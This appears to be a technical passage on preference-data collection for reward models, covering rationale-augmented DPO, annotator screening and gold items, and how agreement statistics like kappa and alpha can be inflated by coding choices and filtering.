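loss = DPO loss − γ × log P(rationale | prompt, chosen response better than rejected response)

The first term trains the model to tell which response is better, and the second trains it to explain why. The constant γ sets the weight of the explanation. Language models wrote the rationales, so the results show what relevant text can add but don't measure the effect of reasons written by people.

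On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the starting model in 60% of comparisons, while DPO with rationales needed 3,000. In direct comparisons, models trained with rationales beat those trained without them more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o judged the comparisons.

When Just and colleagues assigned the rationales to the wrong pairs, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the correct rationales. Ordinary DPO did much better against that model, so irrelevant rationales are probably worse than none. Mismatched comparison IDs could cause this error.

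General rationales, about qualities such as clarity and conciseness, improved the model faster than detailed ones. This is surprising because general statements are of little use for checking annotators. They may help in training because they teach a style that suits many prompts. On Orca, responses averaged 364 characters after training with rationales, compared with 2,021 after ordinary DPO.

More recent reward models write their own reasoning. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained a model to analyse both responses and then score them. Its reward fell by one point for every point of difference between its scores and the human ones. The content of its analysis was unconstrained, and the training used no human rationales. The best such model scored 84.2 on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark than RewardBench, compared with 82.4 for the best conventional reward model, but it used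 over 100 times as much computation per judgment.

This gain may come from the starting model, which had already been trained to reason through problems. When the researchers started with the Llama model they used for conventional reward models, and trained on the whole dataset, the version that wrote an analysis scored 72.5 and the conventional one scored 78.5. The 2024 experiment also started with a Llama model that had no special training in reasoning, which may be another reason rationales did not help.

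The strongest evidence in favour of human rationales comes from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. The researchers used GPT-5 to split the HelpSteer3 rationales into separate points and remove vague ones. The reward model then listed its own reasons before giving a verdict, and another language model checked which of them matched the human points. Its reward was:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × average precision

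Average precision is higher when more reasons match and when the matches come earlier in the list. Suppose the human rationale has four points, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. Precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.42. If the first two reasons had matched instead, it would be 0.5. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is zero regardless of the average precision.

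This model scored 87.1 on RM-Bench and 82.0 on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Those scores are 3 and 7 points higher than with the same kind of training on verdicts alone. The model also found 37% of the points that humans made, up from 25%.

| Experiment | Source of the reasons | Role in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Annotators, free text | The model imitates the text | 1.9 points worse than labels alone |
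| Just and colleagues | Language models | A second term beside the label | Over 60% wins against ordinary DPO |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | The model itself | None, only the scores count | 1.8 points better than conventional models, from a different starting model |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Annotators, split into points | Part of the reward, if the verdict is right | 3 and 7 points better than verdicts alone |

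Human rationales therefore seem to help when the model has to find the same reasons as the annotators, but not when it has to reproduce their wording. A team that wants to try this should first compare annotators' reasons with one another. If two people who prefer the same response share only half of their points, the team shouldn't expect a model to match much more than half.

The team can also make the data easier to use by asking annotators to put each checkable point on its own line. HelpSteer3 did not allow lists, so GPT-5 had to separate the points afterwards.

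## Calibration tasks: training, testing and monitoring annotators

Written reasons help a team see how one annotator applied the guidelines to one comparison. The team also needs to know whether the whole group applies them correctly, and still does so months later. Teams use the word "calibration" for four exercises that answer different parts of this question:

| Exercise | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
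|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Candidates judge comparisons that the team has already answered | Who can't do the task | How carefully people will work once they have passed |
| Practice with feedback | Annotators judge a comparison, then see the team's answer and the reason for it | Which rules people misunderstand | Whether they can apply the rules without help |
| Discussion | Annotators judge the same comparisons alone, then talk about their disagreements | Where the guidelines are unclear | Whether they would agree on new comparisons |
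| Gold items | The team hides comparisons with known answers in live work | How accurate someone is on an ordinary day | How good their judgment is when no answer is certain |

### Entry tests

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wanted annotators who could recognise sensitive content, such as toxic, sexual or political text. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates on four criteria:

- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive
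- agreement with the researchers' rankings of several responses
- the quality of the candidate's own answers to sensitive prompts, on a scale from 1 to 7
- the topics and cultural groups for which the candidate felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% for the two agreement measures and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but made the final choice subjectively. They included the last criterion because they could not legally hire people by demographic group.

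They also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened annotators. The test could still be useful, since its main purpose was to find people who notice sensitive content, but a candidate's agreement with researchers doesn't guarantee later agreement with colleagues.

NVIDIA's first dataset of this kind had a longer entry process. In *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States passed an English assessment and then took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues added requirements for specialists: a relevant degree for science prompts, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for other languages. Such qualifications are evidence of knowledge, but they don't show that someone will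 follow the guidelines. An experienced programmer may still forget to check whether the code has enough comments, as these guidelines required.

Pass rates vary widely. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), 787 people took a test of 20 items that experts had already annotated, and 167 passed. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, six of eight annotators passed a 50-item test. A low pass rate could mean that the test was demanding, the candidates were unsuitable or the instructions were unclear.

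Less is known about the largest companies' current practice. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data, found no further information about how OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-4 and later work.

### Practice with feedback

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's earlier study of summaries, gives one of the most detailed accounts of annotator training. The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few hired annotators before writing instructions for a larger group.

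New annotators completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept people who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers. Feedback continued after training through a chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements.

On one set of comparisons, the annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the annotators agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. More training could hardly have raised the 77% figure, because an annotator can't agree with two researchers who give opposite answers.

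Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. An annotator's agreement may be low because the batch was hard, so a team should compare annotators only on the same items or on items of similar difficulty.

### A full calibration cycle

*PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, combines several of these exercises. Annotators received individual reports on their errors, discussed difficult cases as a group and then had to reach a set level of agreement with expert labels. A similar cycle for preference data could use 120 comparisons:

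1. **Check the guidelines.** A language model can search the draft for vague definitions and missing edge cases. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of language models, recommends doing this before annotators see the task, but warns that it won't reveal disagreements that depend on expert knowledge.
2. **Choose the comparisons.** They should cover every major topic and include easy, hard and borderline cases. The team splits them at random into two sets of 60 and puts one aside.
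3. **Label independently.** Each annotator judges the first 60 alone and writes a short reason for each choice.
4. **Compare the answers.** The team sorts the disagreements by topic, by criterion and by annotator.
5. **Discuss the disagreements.** Annotators read out their written reasons before the team gives its own view, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person. For each case, the group decides whether someone missed an error, someone misread a rule, the guidelines have a gap or people have different tastes. *Thomson* suggests naming a neutral expert in advance to settle deadlocks.
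6. **Revise the guidelines.** The team fills the gaps it found and saves a new version.
7. **Test on new items.** The same annotators judge the 60 comparisons that nobody has discussed.

The independent answers from step 3 should stay in the judgments table. An answer the group agreed on in step 5 belongs in a separate field, because counting it with the independent answers would inflate any agreement rate.

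Testing annotators on new comparisons after discussion measures improvement better than repeating the first 60, which can exaggerate it. Suppose two annotators initially agree on 43 of the 60 (72%), discuss the other 17 and then agree on all 60. On a new set of 60, they agree on 46 (77%). Agreement rises by 28 percentage points on the original set but by only 5 on the new one. With so few comparisons, even those 5 points could be chance.

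Most of the false gain comes from memory, since people can recall what the group decided without understanding the rule behind it. Some of it would appear even without discussion. If each annotator randomly changes 10% of their choices when they see a comparison again, two people who disagreed the first time will agree the second time in 18% of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

The OpenAI researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Discussion evidently settled most of their differences, though the agreement rate doesn't distinguish cases where someone noticed a real error from cases where someone just gave in.

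For *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers rightly trained before testing their agreement. They held several rounds of discussion and trial coding, then independently coded the same 200 items from HH-RLHF. They reached 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure interpreted like kappa. This is good evidence that they understood the categories in the same way, provided that none of the 200 items had come up in the earlier discussions. However, they were coding which human value each text expressed, such as information seeking or justice, rather than choosing between responses, so a team collecting preferences shouldn't take 0.85 as its target.

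Evidence that revised guidelines improve preference data is harder to find. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after NVIDIA and its vendor clarified several edge cases, including how to judge a response to an unclear prompt. But the team also kept only the three annotations that agreed most, and the vendor removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Both steps raise agreement even if nobody's judgment improves, so the clarifications may explain only part of the gain.

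### How much a gold score shows

An annotator who gets 17 of 20 gold items right has a score of 85%, but their true accuracy could be quite different. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of gold items and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 17 correct answers out of 20, the formula gives 0.79 ± 0.15, or about 64% to 95%.

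| Correct answers | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 34 of 40 | 85% | 71% to 93% |
| 170 of 200 | 85% | 79% to 89% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

An annotator who scores 17 out of 20 could, in the long run, get a third of such items wrong or only one in twenty. Even a perfect score on 20 items is compatible with an accuracy of 84%.

This matters most when a team uses the score to dismiss people. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, which is 16 of 20 or 160 of 200:

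| True accuracy | Chance of failing with 20 items | Chance of failing with 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 17% | 2% |
| 70% | 76% | 99.9% |

If the team gives a new 20-item test every month, an annotator with a true accuracy of 85% has an 89% chance of failing at least once in a year. A rule that dismisses people after one failure would eventually remove almost everyone, including most good annotators. Combining the results of several tests and reading the wrong answers before deciding is much safer. Three errors on obvious comparisons suggest carelessness, but an annotator who makes three errors on medical prompts may need a different topic.

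Short tests are more acceptable for hiring, because a wrong decision does the team less harm and a candidate can try again. They still let many weak candidates through. If half of 1,000 candidates are 85% accurate and half are 70% accurate, about 415 of the stronger group and 119 of the weaker group will pass the 20-item test, so more than a fifth of the people hired will be below the standard.

Longer tests are affordable when they are part of normal work. At two minutes per item and $35 an hour, 200 gold items cost about $233 per annotator. If 5% of items are gold, an annotator who judges 200 comparisons a week needs 20 weeks to complete them.

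Removing weak annotators doesn't always improve the data. In the 2020 summarization study, leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not make the reward model more accurate. A mediocre annotator's labels still contain information, and removing them shrinks the dataset.

Dismissing annotators can also bias a result if the people who choose whom to exclude know which outcome they want. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study with 46 contractors, left this decision to a separate team, which could exclude annotators only for reasons unrelated to the study's two metrics, such as failed attention checks. The team excluded one person, and restoring their 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. Any project that removes annotators can report its results with and without their data.

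### Choosing gold items

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold items should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary comparisons. In one of their models, an annotator pays attention to a share θ of the items and guesses on the rest. If an attentive person gets an item right with probability p, the expected score is:

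expected score = θ × p + (1 − θ) × 0.5

On items that attentive people get right 95% of the time, an annotator who guesses on half the items scores 72.5%. If attentive people get the items right only 60% of the time, the same annotator scores 55%, and distinguishing that annotator from an attentive one would take dozens of times as many items.

Gold items should have a similar format to ordinary items because annotators may take more care when they recognise a test. Surveys often include questions that tell people to click a particular answer. In an experiment on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, Liu and colleagues found that realistic gold items were better at showing how people worked than these questions were.

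They also studied the effect of paying annotators a bonus for passing. If an annotator's accuracy is fixed, the risk of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as the number of gold items grows. But annotators who know about the bonus can adjust their effort to it, and the rate becomes proportional to 1/√(n log n). Going from 20 to 200 items then reduces the problem only by a factor of about four. Bonuses also make short tests less fair, because a careful annotator taking the 20-item test above would lose the bonus through bad luck about one month in six.

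Gold items are impossible in some settings. ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers to their own question and asks which they prefer, and OpenAI can't know the right choice in advance. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two answers from models of different strength. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often, while careless users should choose each about equally often. But someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would also look careless.

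### Do gold items teach people to imitate researchers?

Annotators who lose work when they disagree with the researchers will learn to predict what the researchers would choose. The dataset then contains the opinions of a few researchers, copied by hundreds of annotators. Agreement would be high because everyone has learned the same answers, so measuring it would not reveal the problem.

This was largely intentional in the 2020 summarization study. The researchers defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired annotators because they couldn't label everything themselves. They warned that researchers' labels are probably an inappropriate standard for tasks where people may disagree about what a model should do. For those tasks, they recommended involving the people the technology affects.

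It is best to limit gold items to comparisons whose answers someone outside the team can confirm from a reliable source or from an explicit instruction in the prompt. The oxygen example from the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines qualifies because anyone can confirm the worse response's errors, but the choice between sympathy and advice after a failed driving test does not. The ibuprofen example qualifies only after the team adds its exception for dangerous errors, so the team needs to record the guideline version with every gold answer.

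This solves most of the problem, but it narrows the test. In the TikTok study, pairs of annotators agreed on 56–69% of items about contested topics and on over 90% of items about clear-cut ones. An annotator could therefore score 95% on gold items and still make unusual choices on difficult comparisons. The score also doesn't indicate whether a person or a chatbot gave the answers. Discussion works better for contested cases, as long as nobody loses pay for holding a minority view.

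Annotators may still guess that only facts and instructions count, and so neglect tone. The team can check for this by asking people who never saw the gold items to judge a sample of the same comparisons. Independent judges are also useful for testing the finished model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), another OpenAI study, calls it perilous to evaluate a model with the same annotators who trained it, because the model may have learned to exploit their quirks.

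### Expert and general annotators

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared highly educated internal annotators, who had several rounds of training, with people hired from the general public on 209 pairs of responses. Both groups could answer "better", "same" or "worse". Their answers matched in 70% of cases and were opposite in only 4.5%. With the "same" answers left out, 77% matched and 6.5% were opposite.

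In the remaining quarter of all 209 cases, one group saw a difference and the other did not. General annotators seem to rarely reverse the trained group's order, but the two groups often disagree about whether there is a difference at all. If the trained group noticed more, its extra labels are valuable. This can't be confirmed from the study, because it had no independent answers and the groups differed in education and employment as well as training. All responses came from one model, Baichuan2-13B, and mistakes by stronger models may be harder for non-experts to notice.

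Several general annotators can sometimes replace an expert. In the TikTok study, an expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. These figures are probably a best case, because hate speech requires less specialised knowledge than tax law or physics. It is sensible to give all comparisons to general annotators first, then send experts any that have split votes or cover technical subjects. Technical comparisons need an expert even when the vote is unanimous, because people without the relevant knowledge can all miss the same error.

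### Drift over time

Annotators' standards can change after training because they forget rules, develop shortcuts or get used to better models. Most projects check for such changes by giving several people the same items. In the 2020 study, 10–20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool. A later OpenAI project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), generally shared 5% of tasks between ten people. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* calculated agreement after every 20 samples and sent annotators a reminder of the rules if alpha fell below 0.70. With so few samples, alpha will sometimes fall below 0.70 by chance, but an unnecessary reminder does little harm.

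Shared items show when one annotator's labeling drifts from the group's, but not when everyone's drifts in the same way, because agreement stays high. If the whole team gradually stops checking facts, only gold items or new expert labels will show it.

Changes across a group are also easier to measure than changes in one annotator. If one annotator's score falls from 90 of 100 gold items in March to 80 of 100 in June, the 95% interval for the drop runs from almost zero to about 20 points. A team of 40 people who each answer 20 gold items a month produces 800 answers a month, enough to detect a fall from 90% to 85% between two months.

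A rising score can be misleading too, since annotators may recognise old gold items or share the answers. The team should retire items regularly, and always after giving feedback on them. It should also avoid questions whose answers change, such as who holds a political office. It can compare scores on gold items from the start and end of long sessions to find out whether they fall because people are tired.

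If a project uses several vendors, some differences between their annotators' judgments may come from training. Wang and colleagues suggest that one HelpSteer3-Preference vendor may have taught its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgments. The vendors' prompts also differed, so the cause is uncertain. Having both vendors' annotators judge the same small set of comparisons would separate the two explanations.

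### Paying for training

Teams should pay annotators for all calibration work, including practice, discussion and failed entry tests. An annotator who earns nothing for reading new guidelines has a reason to skim them. Paying per comparison creates a similar problem, because careful reading lowers an annotator's hourly income. OpenAI paid annotators hourly in its summarization study, regardless of how many comparisons they completed.

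Many data workers have worse conditions. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a technology workers' union and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 people in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. A union's survey may attract people with complaints, but the answers suggest that some apparent carelessness results from the employer's choices.

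Annotators also need a way to challenge a gold answer. Translated, one of the HelpSteer3-Preference vendors, lets people appeal bad ratings and disciplinary decisions. Appeals protect workers who fail a short test by chance. They also help the team, because several objections to the same gold item often mean that its answer is wrong.

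## Measuring agreement between annotators

When several annotators judge the same comparisons, a team can calculate how much they agree. The result depends on which coefficient the team uses, how it codes the labels and which labels it leaves out. Changing any of these can turn a poor figure into an excellent one, even if the annotators' answers stay the same.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

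Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, judge the same 100 comparisons:

| | Ben chose response 1 | Ben chose response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana chose response 1 | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Ana chose response 2 | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

They gave the same answer in 73 cases, so their raw agreement is 0.73. But two people who flipped coins would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

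kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what Ana and Ben would reach if each chose responses 1 and 2 at their own observed rates, but independently of the other. Both would choose response 1 in 0.55 × 0.52 of cases and response 2 in 0.45 × 0.48, which adds up to 0.502. Kappa is therefore (0.73 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.46, which means their agreement was 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

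If annotators choose both options equally often, the expected agreement is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to 2 × agreement − 1. Readers can use this to check published numbers. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people picked the more persuasive of two arguments and agreed 56.0% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simplified formula gives 0.12, and the paper reports 0.118 for a related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha.

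### Several annotators, missing labels and graded answers

Cohen's kappa works for two people who judged the same items. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger groups. For each comparison, it takes the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer:

agreement on one comparison = Σ n(c) × (n(c) − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of annotators and n(c) is the number who chose option c. If four annotators split three to one, the result is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. A two-two split gives 0.33. The observed agreement is the average of these results over all comparisons, and the expected agreement is calculated from all annotators' pooled labels.

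Suppose four annotators are unanimous on 40 of 100 comparisons, split three to one on 40 and split evenly on 20. Their average pairwise agreement is 0.67, and kappa is 0.33 if both options are equally common. A paper could also report "80% agreement" for these data, because 80 of the 100 comparisons have a majority. Readers therefore need to check which measure a paper uses.

Fleiss's kappa needs the same number of labels for every comparison. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't, and it starts from disagreement:

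alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The team chooses how to measure disagreement. For a two-way choice, different answers count as 1 and matching answers as 0. For graded answers, the team can use the squared difference between the scores.

Quadratic-weighted kappa also uses squared differences, but for two annotators:

weighted kappa = 1 − Σ (i − j)² × O(i, j) / Σ (i − j)² × E(i, j)

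O(i, j) is the share of comparisons that one annotator scored i and the other j, and E(i, j) is the share expected by chance. On the HelpSteer scale, a disagreement between −3 and 3 has a weight of 36, while one between −1 and 1 has a weight of 4. *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a platform for grading annotations, extends this formula to any number of annotators per item.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. With k options, and p(c) for the share of all labels that went to option c, it is:

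expected agreement = Σ p(c) × (1 − p(c)) / (k − 1)

This number falls when one label dominates, whereas the expected agreement in kappa rises. The table follows the guide in *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) and adds each coefficient's value for Ana and Ben.

| Coefficient | Annotators per comparison | Missing labels | Graded answers | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | No | 0.458 |
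| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Two | No | Yes | 0.458 |
| Fleiss's kappa | Any fixed number | No | No | 0.457 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, can vary | Yes | Yes | 0.460 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more, can vary | Yes | Through a variant, AC2 | 0.463 |

With two balanced options, the choice of coefficient hardly matters. For most preference projects, alpha is the most practical because annotators come and go and few judge the same items. *HelpSteer2* used Cohen's kappa rather than a measure for larger groups because its roughly 1,000 annotators rarely shared samples. That seems a better argument for alpha, since Cohen's kappa assumes that each column of the table holds one person's ratings, and in a dataset like this the columns mix ratings from hundreds of people.

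Agreement figures can also be skewed when some comparisons have more labels than others. *HelpSteer2* added two more annotators when the first three disagreed strongly. Suppose 80 comparisons have three labels each and 80% agreement, and 20 harder ones have five labels each and 50% agreement. The average over comparisons is 74%, but pooling all pairs of labels gives 66%, because each harder comparison contributes ten pairs and each of the others only three. Using only the first three labels of each comparison avoids this imbalance.

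### What the weights hide

Quadratic weighting combines two things, which response people prefer and how strongly. Consider two invented datasets in which both responses win equally often:

- Ana and Ben always prefer the same response, but Ana always answers "slightly better" and Ben always answers "much better".
- Both always answer "much better", but they prefer different responses in 20% of comparisons.

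In the first dataset, the scores always differ by 2 points, so the squared difference is 4, compared with an average of 10 expected by chance. In the second, the average squared difference is 0.2 × 36 = 7.2, compared with 18 expected by chance. Weighted kappa is 0.6 for both datasets, but only the first would give perfectly consistent training pairs, so teams should report agreement on the preferred response alongside any weighted statistic.

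The choice of weights can also change how strong agreement appears in a small sample. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters placed seven safety mechanisms on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. One more match would have raised the quadratic figure to 0.87.

A similar choice probably explains the gap between two agreement scores in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), where three raters each judged 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues. The paper reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.52 and an alpha of 0.59 for the same 1,200 votes. With that many votes, the two should be almost identical if the labels are treated as unordered, so alpha was probably calculated with a tie counted as halfway between the two preferences.

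### The same judgments, coded two ways

Now suppose that every comparison pairs a response from one model with a response from a much weaker one. Ana and Ben each prefer the stronger model's response in 91 of 100 comparisons. They agree on 88, both choosing the stronger model's response in 85 and the weaker model's in 3, and disagree on the other 12.

If the labels are "stronger model" and "weaker model", the expected agreement is 0.91² + 0.09² = 0.836, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27. If the labels are instead "response 1" and "response 2", assigned at random, each annotator chooses response 1 about half the time, so the expected agreement drops to about 0.5 and kappa rises to about 0.76.

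Both calculations are correct. Coding by model compares Ana and Ben with two people who pick the stronger model 91% of the time without reading anything. Coding by response number compares them with two people flipping coins. Response number is the more natural choice for training data, because the team wants to know whether another annotator would have produced the same training pair.

Coding by model is still useful because it shows how little Ana and Ben agree about when the weaker model's response is better. Ana preferred the weaker model's response in 9 comparisons, and Ben agreed in only 3 of them. These comparisons matter because a reward model could get the others right just by recognising the stronger model's style.

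*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) recommends calculating agreement separately for each label when one label is rare. The team doubles the number of items for which both annotators chose a label, then divides by the total number of times the two annotators chose it. This gives 2 × 85 / 182 = 93% for the stronger model and 2 × 3 / 18 = 33% for the weaker one. Together, these figures are more informative than any single coefficient.

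AC1 is 0.86 when the labels are coded by model, but this doesn't settle the matter, because two people who independently chose the stronger model at random 91% of the time would still get 0.80. *Multi-Label Agreement* warns that AC1 can be positive even when annotators answer independently.

### Kappa of zero at 99.5% agreement

An extreme case comes from *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants apply a user's stored preference in the right situations. Two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. The agreement expected by chance is 1 × 0.995, also 99.5%, so kappa is zero.

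In another check, one annotator rejected 3 of 400 requests as unnatural or unanswerable and the other rejected 6. None of the rejections overlapped, so agreement was 97.75% and kappa was −0.010. On another question, both gave the same answer all 400 times, which leaves kappa undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

The same two annotators agreed on 99.25% of situations when judging whether a preference applied, with a kappa of 0.985. That question had about as many positive answers as negative ones, so there was enough variation to show that they could tell the cases apart and were not careless.

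Statisticians disagree about how to treat such data. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the labels, as if annotators had assigned every label at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to show high reliability when the items are nearly all alike. For the 200 pairs, AC1 is 0.99, which correctly reflects that the annotators nearly always gave the same answer. The kappa of zero is also correct, since these answers don't show whether both annotators would notice a bad pair.

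These were checks of the benchmark, not preference votes, but preference projects also have rare labels, such as safety flags and "neither response is valid". A team should add more of these cases to the shared sample to find out whether annotators notice them.

Graded answers have the same problem when nearly all scores are close together. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators rated the coherence of written justifications from 0 to 10. Their scores differed by only 0.46 points on average, yet alpha was −0.043. Across all the qualities they rated, alpha averaged 0.157 and AC2 averaged 0.764. A table of average differences is easier to interpret than either coefficient.

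### What filtering does to the figure

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report quadratic-weighted kappa at three stages:

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All raw preferences | 0.489 |
| The three closest judgments of each comparison, without comparisons where these differ by more than 2 | 0.843 |
| The same, without comparisons whose overall score is 0 | 0.878 |

Nobody judged anything again between these stages. The filter removed disagreement, and kappa then measured how much was left.

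The filter can raise agreement even when annotators answer at random. Suppose they flip coins to choose between two options, and the team keeps the three answers that agree most. Kappa is 0 with three annotators, 0.5 with four, and 1 with five, because at least three of five answers always match.

The actual rule for the six-option scale has a similar effect. If three annotators each pick an option at random, their scores fall within 2 points of each other in 60 of the 216 possible combinations. Among those 60, weighted kappa is 0.83. Removing the overall scores of 0 leaves 54 combinations and raises kappa to 0.86. Annotators choosing at random could therefore come close to the published 0.843 and 0.878. The scale has no zero, so −1 and 1 are two points apart. If a program numbers the options from 1 to 6 instead, those two options are only one point apart, and the kappas for random choices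 fall to 0.76 and 0.77.

The real annotators did much better than chance. Their raw kappa was 0.489 rather than zero, and the spread rule removed 10% of their comparisons, while it would remove 72% of random ones. Any paper that reports agreement after filtering should therefore also give the raw figure and the share of data removed.

Of the three values, 0.489 is the best guide to how well two new annotators from the same pool would agree on a new comparison. The value of 0.878 measures how similar the labels are after filtering, and the filter itself accounts for part of that similarity.

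Neither value measures the reliability of the combined label, which is what the reward model learns from. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) argues for reporting this separately, since an average of several people's answers is more stable than one person's. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough estimate from r, the reliability of a single label:

reliability of an average of k labels = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

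With r = 0.489 and three labels, the formula gives 0.74. Weighted kappa only approximates r, but 0.74 is probably a fairer figure for unfiltered three-person averages than 0.489 or 0.878.

Agreement in the older *HelpSteer2* ratings also rose with filtering. Clearer guidelines and a first round of filtering raised weighted kappa for helpfulness to 0.706, and a final filter raised it to 0.791. By then, the team and its vendor had excluded about half of all annotations. Researchers in other fields also filter before measuring agreement. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) contrasts its own figures, calculated on all texts, with those of an earlier study that kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed.

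### Published figures compared

| Dataset | Agreement | Measure | Compared people | Filtering before the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 72.6% | Raw agreement | Screened annotators with each other | None reported |
| InstructGPT | 77.3% | Raw agreement | Unscreened annotators with each other | None reported |
| HH-RLHF | About 63% | Raw agreement | Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers | Crowdworkers' weakest preferences removed |
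| MultiPref | 0.268 | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Annotators with each other | None, ties included |
| HelpSteer2, from ratings | 0.389 | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Annotators with each other | None |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Annotators with each other | None reported |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 0.890 | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Annotators with each other | Invalid comparisons, outliers and wide disagreements removed |

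The 73% and 89% in the top and bottom rows are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The raw percentages are the easiest to put on a common scale. If both options were equally common and there were no ties, the 72.6% that Ouyang and colleagues report would be a kappa of 0.45, and the 63% from Bai and colleagues would be 0.26.

The HH-RLHF figure needs the most caution. It comes from about 320 examples, so its margin of error is roughly 5 points. Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was unusually hard, but the dataset left out comparisons on which the worker had only the weakest preference, which should have made agreement easier. The figure also doesn't show how far crowdworkers agreed with one another.

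Zhang and colleagues included every annotation when they calculated the figures for MultiPref and the HelpSteer2 ratings. MultiPref's 0.268 is the lowest weighted kappa in the table, but its annotators were an unusually mixed group, with two experts and two crowdworkers for each comparison. In the part of MultiPref that Kaufmann and colleagues used, 26% of the answers were ties. With three options in these proportions, two people would agree by chance only about 34% of the time, so a raw percentage for MultiPref would not be comparable with one for InstructGPT either.

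The HelpSteer2 agreement figure of 0.389 comes from subtracting one response's rating from the other's, while the 0.489 for HelpSteer2-Preference comes from asking annotators directly which response they preferred. Subtraction combines the errors of two ratings, which may explain part of the gap.

Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers for HelpSteer3-Preference's agreement of 0.890. Without a raw figure, readers cannot separate the effects of these measures. The paper compares 0.890 with 0.878, which it gives as the agreement for the older dataset's 9,125 comparisons. However, the 2024 paper reports 0.878 only for the 7,118 comparisons left after removing those with an overall score of 0. HelpSteer3-Preference kept such comparisons in its analysis, so the matching older figure seems to be 0.843, which would make the improvement larger than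 the paper suggests.

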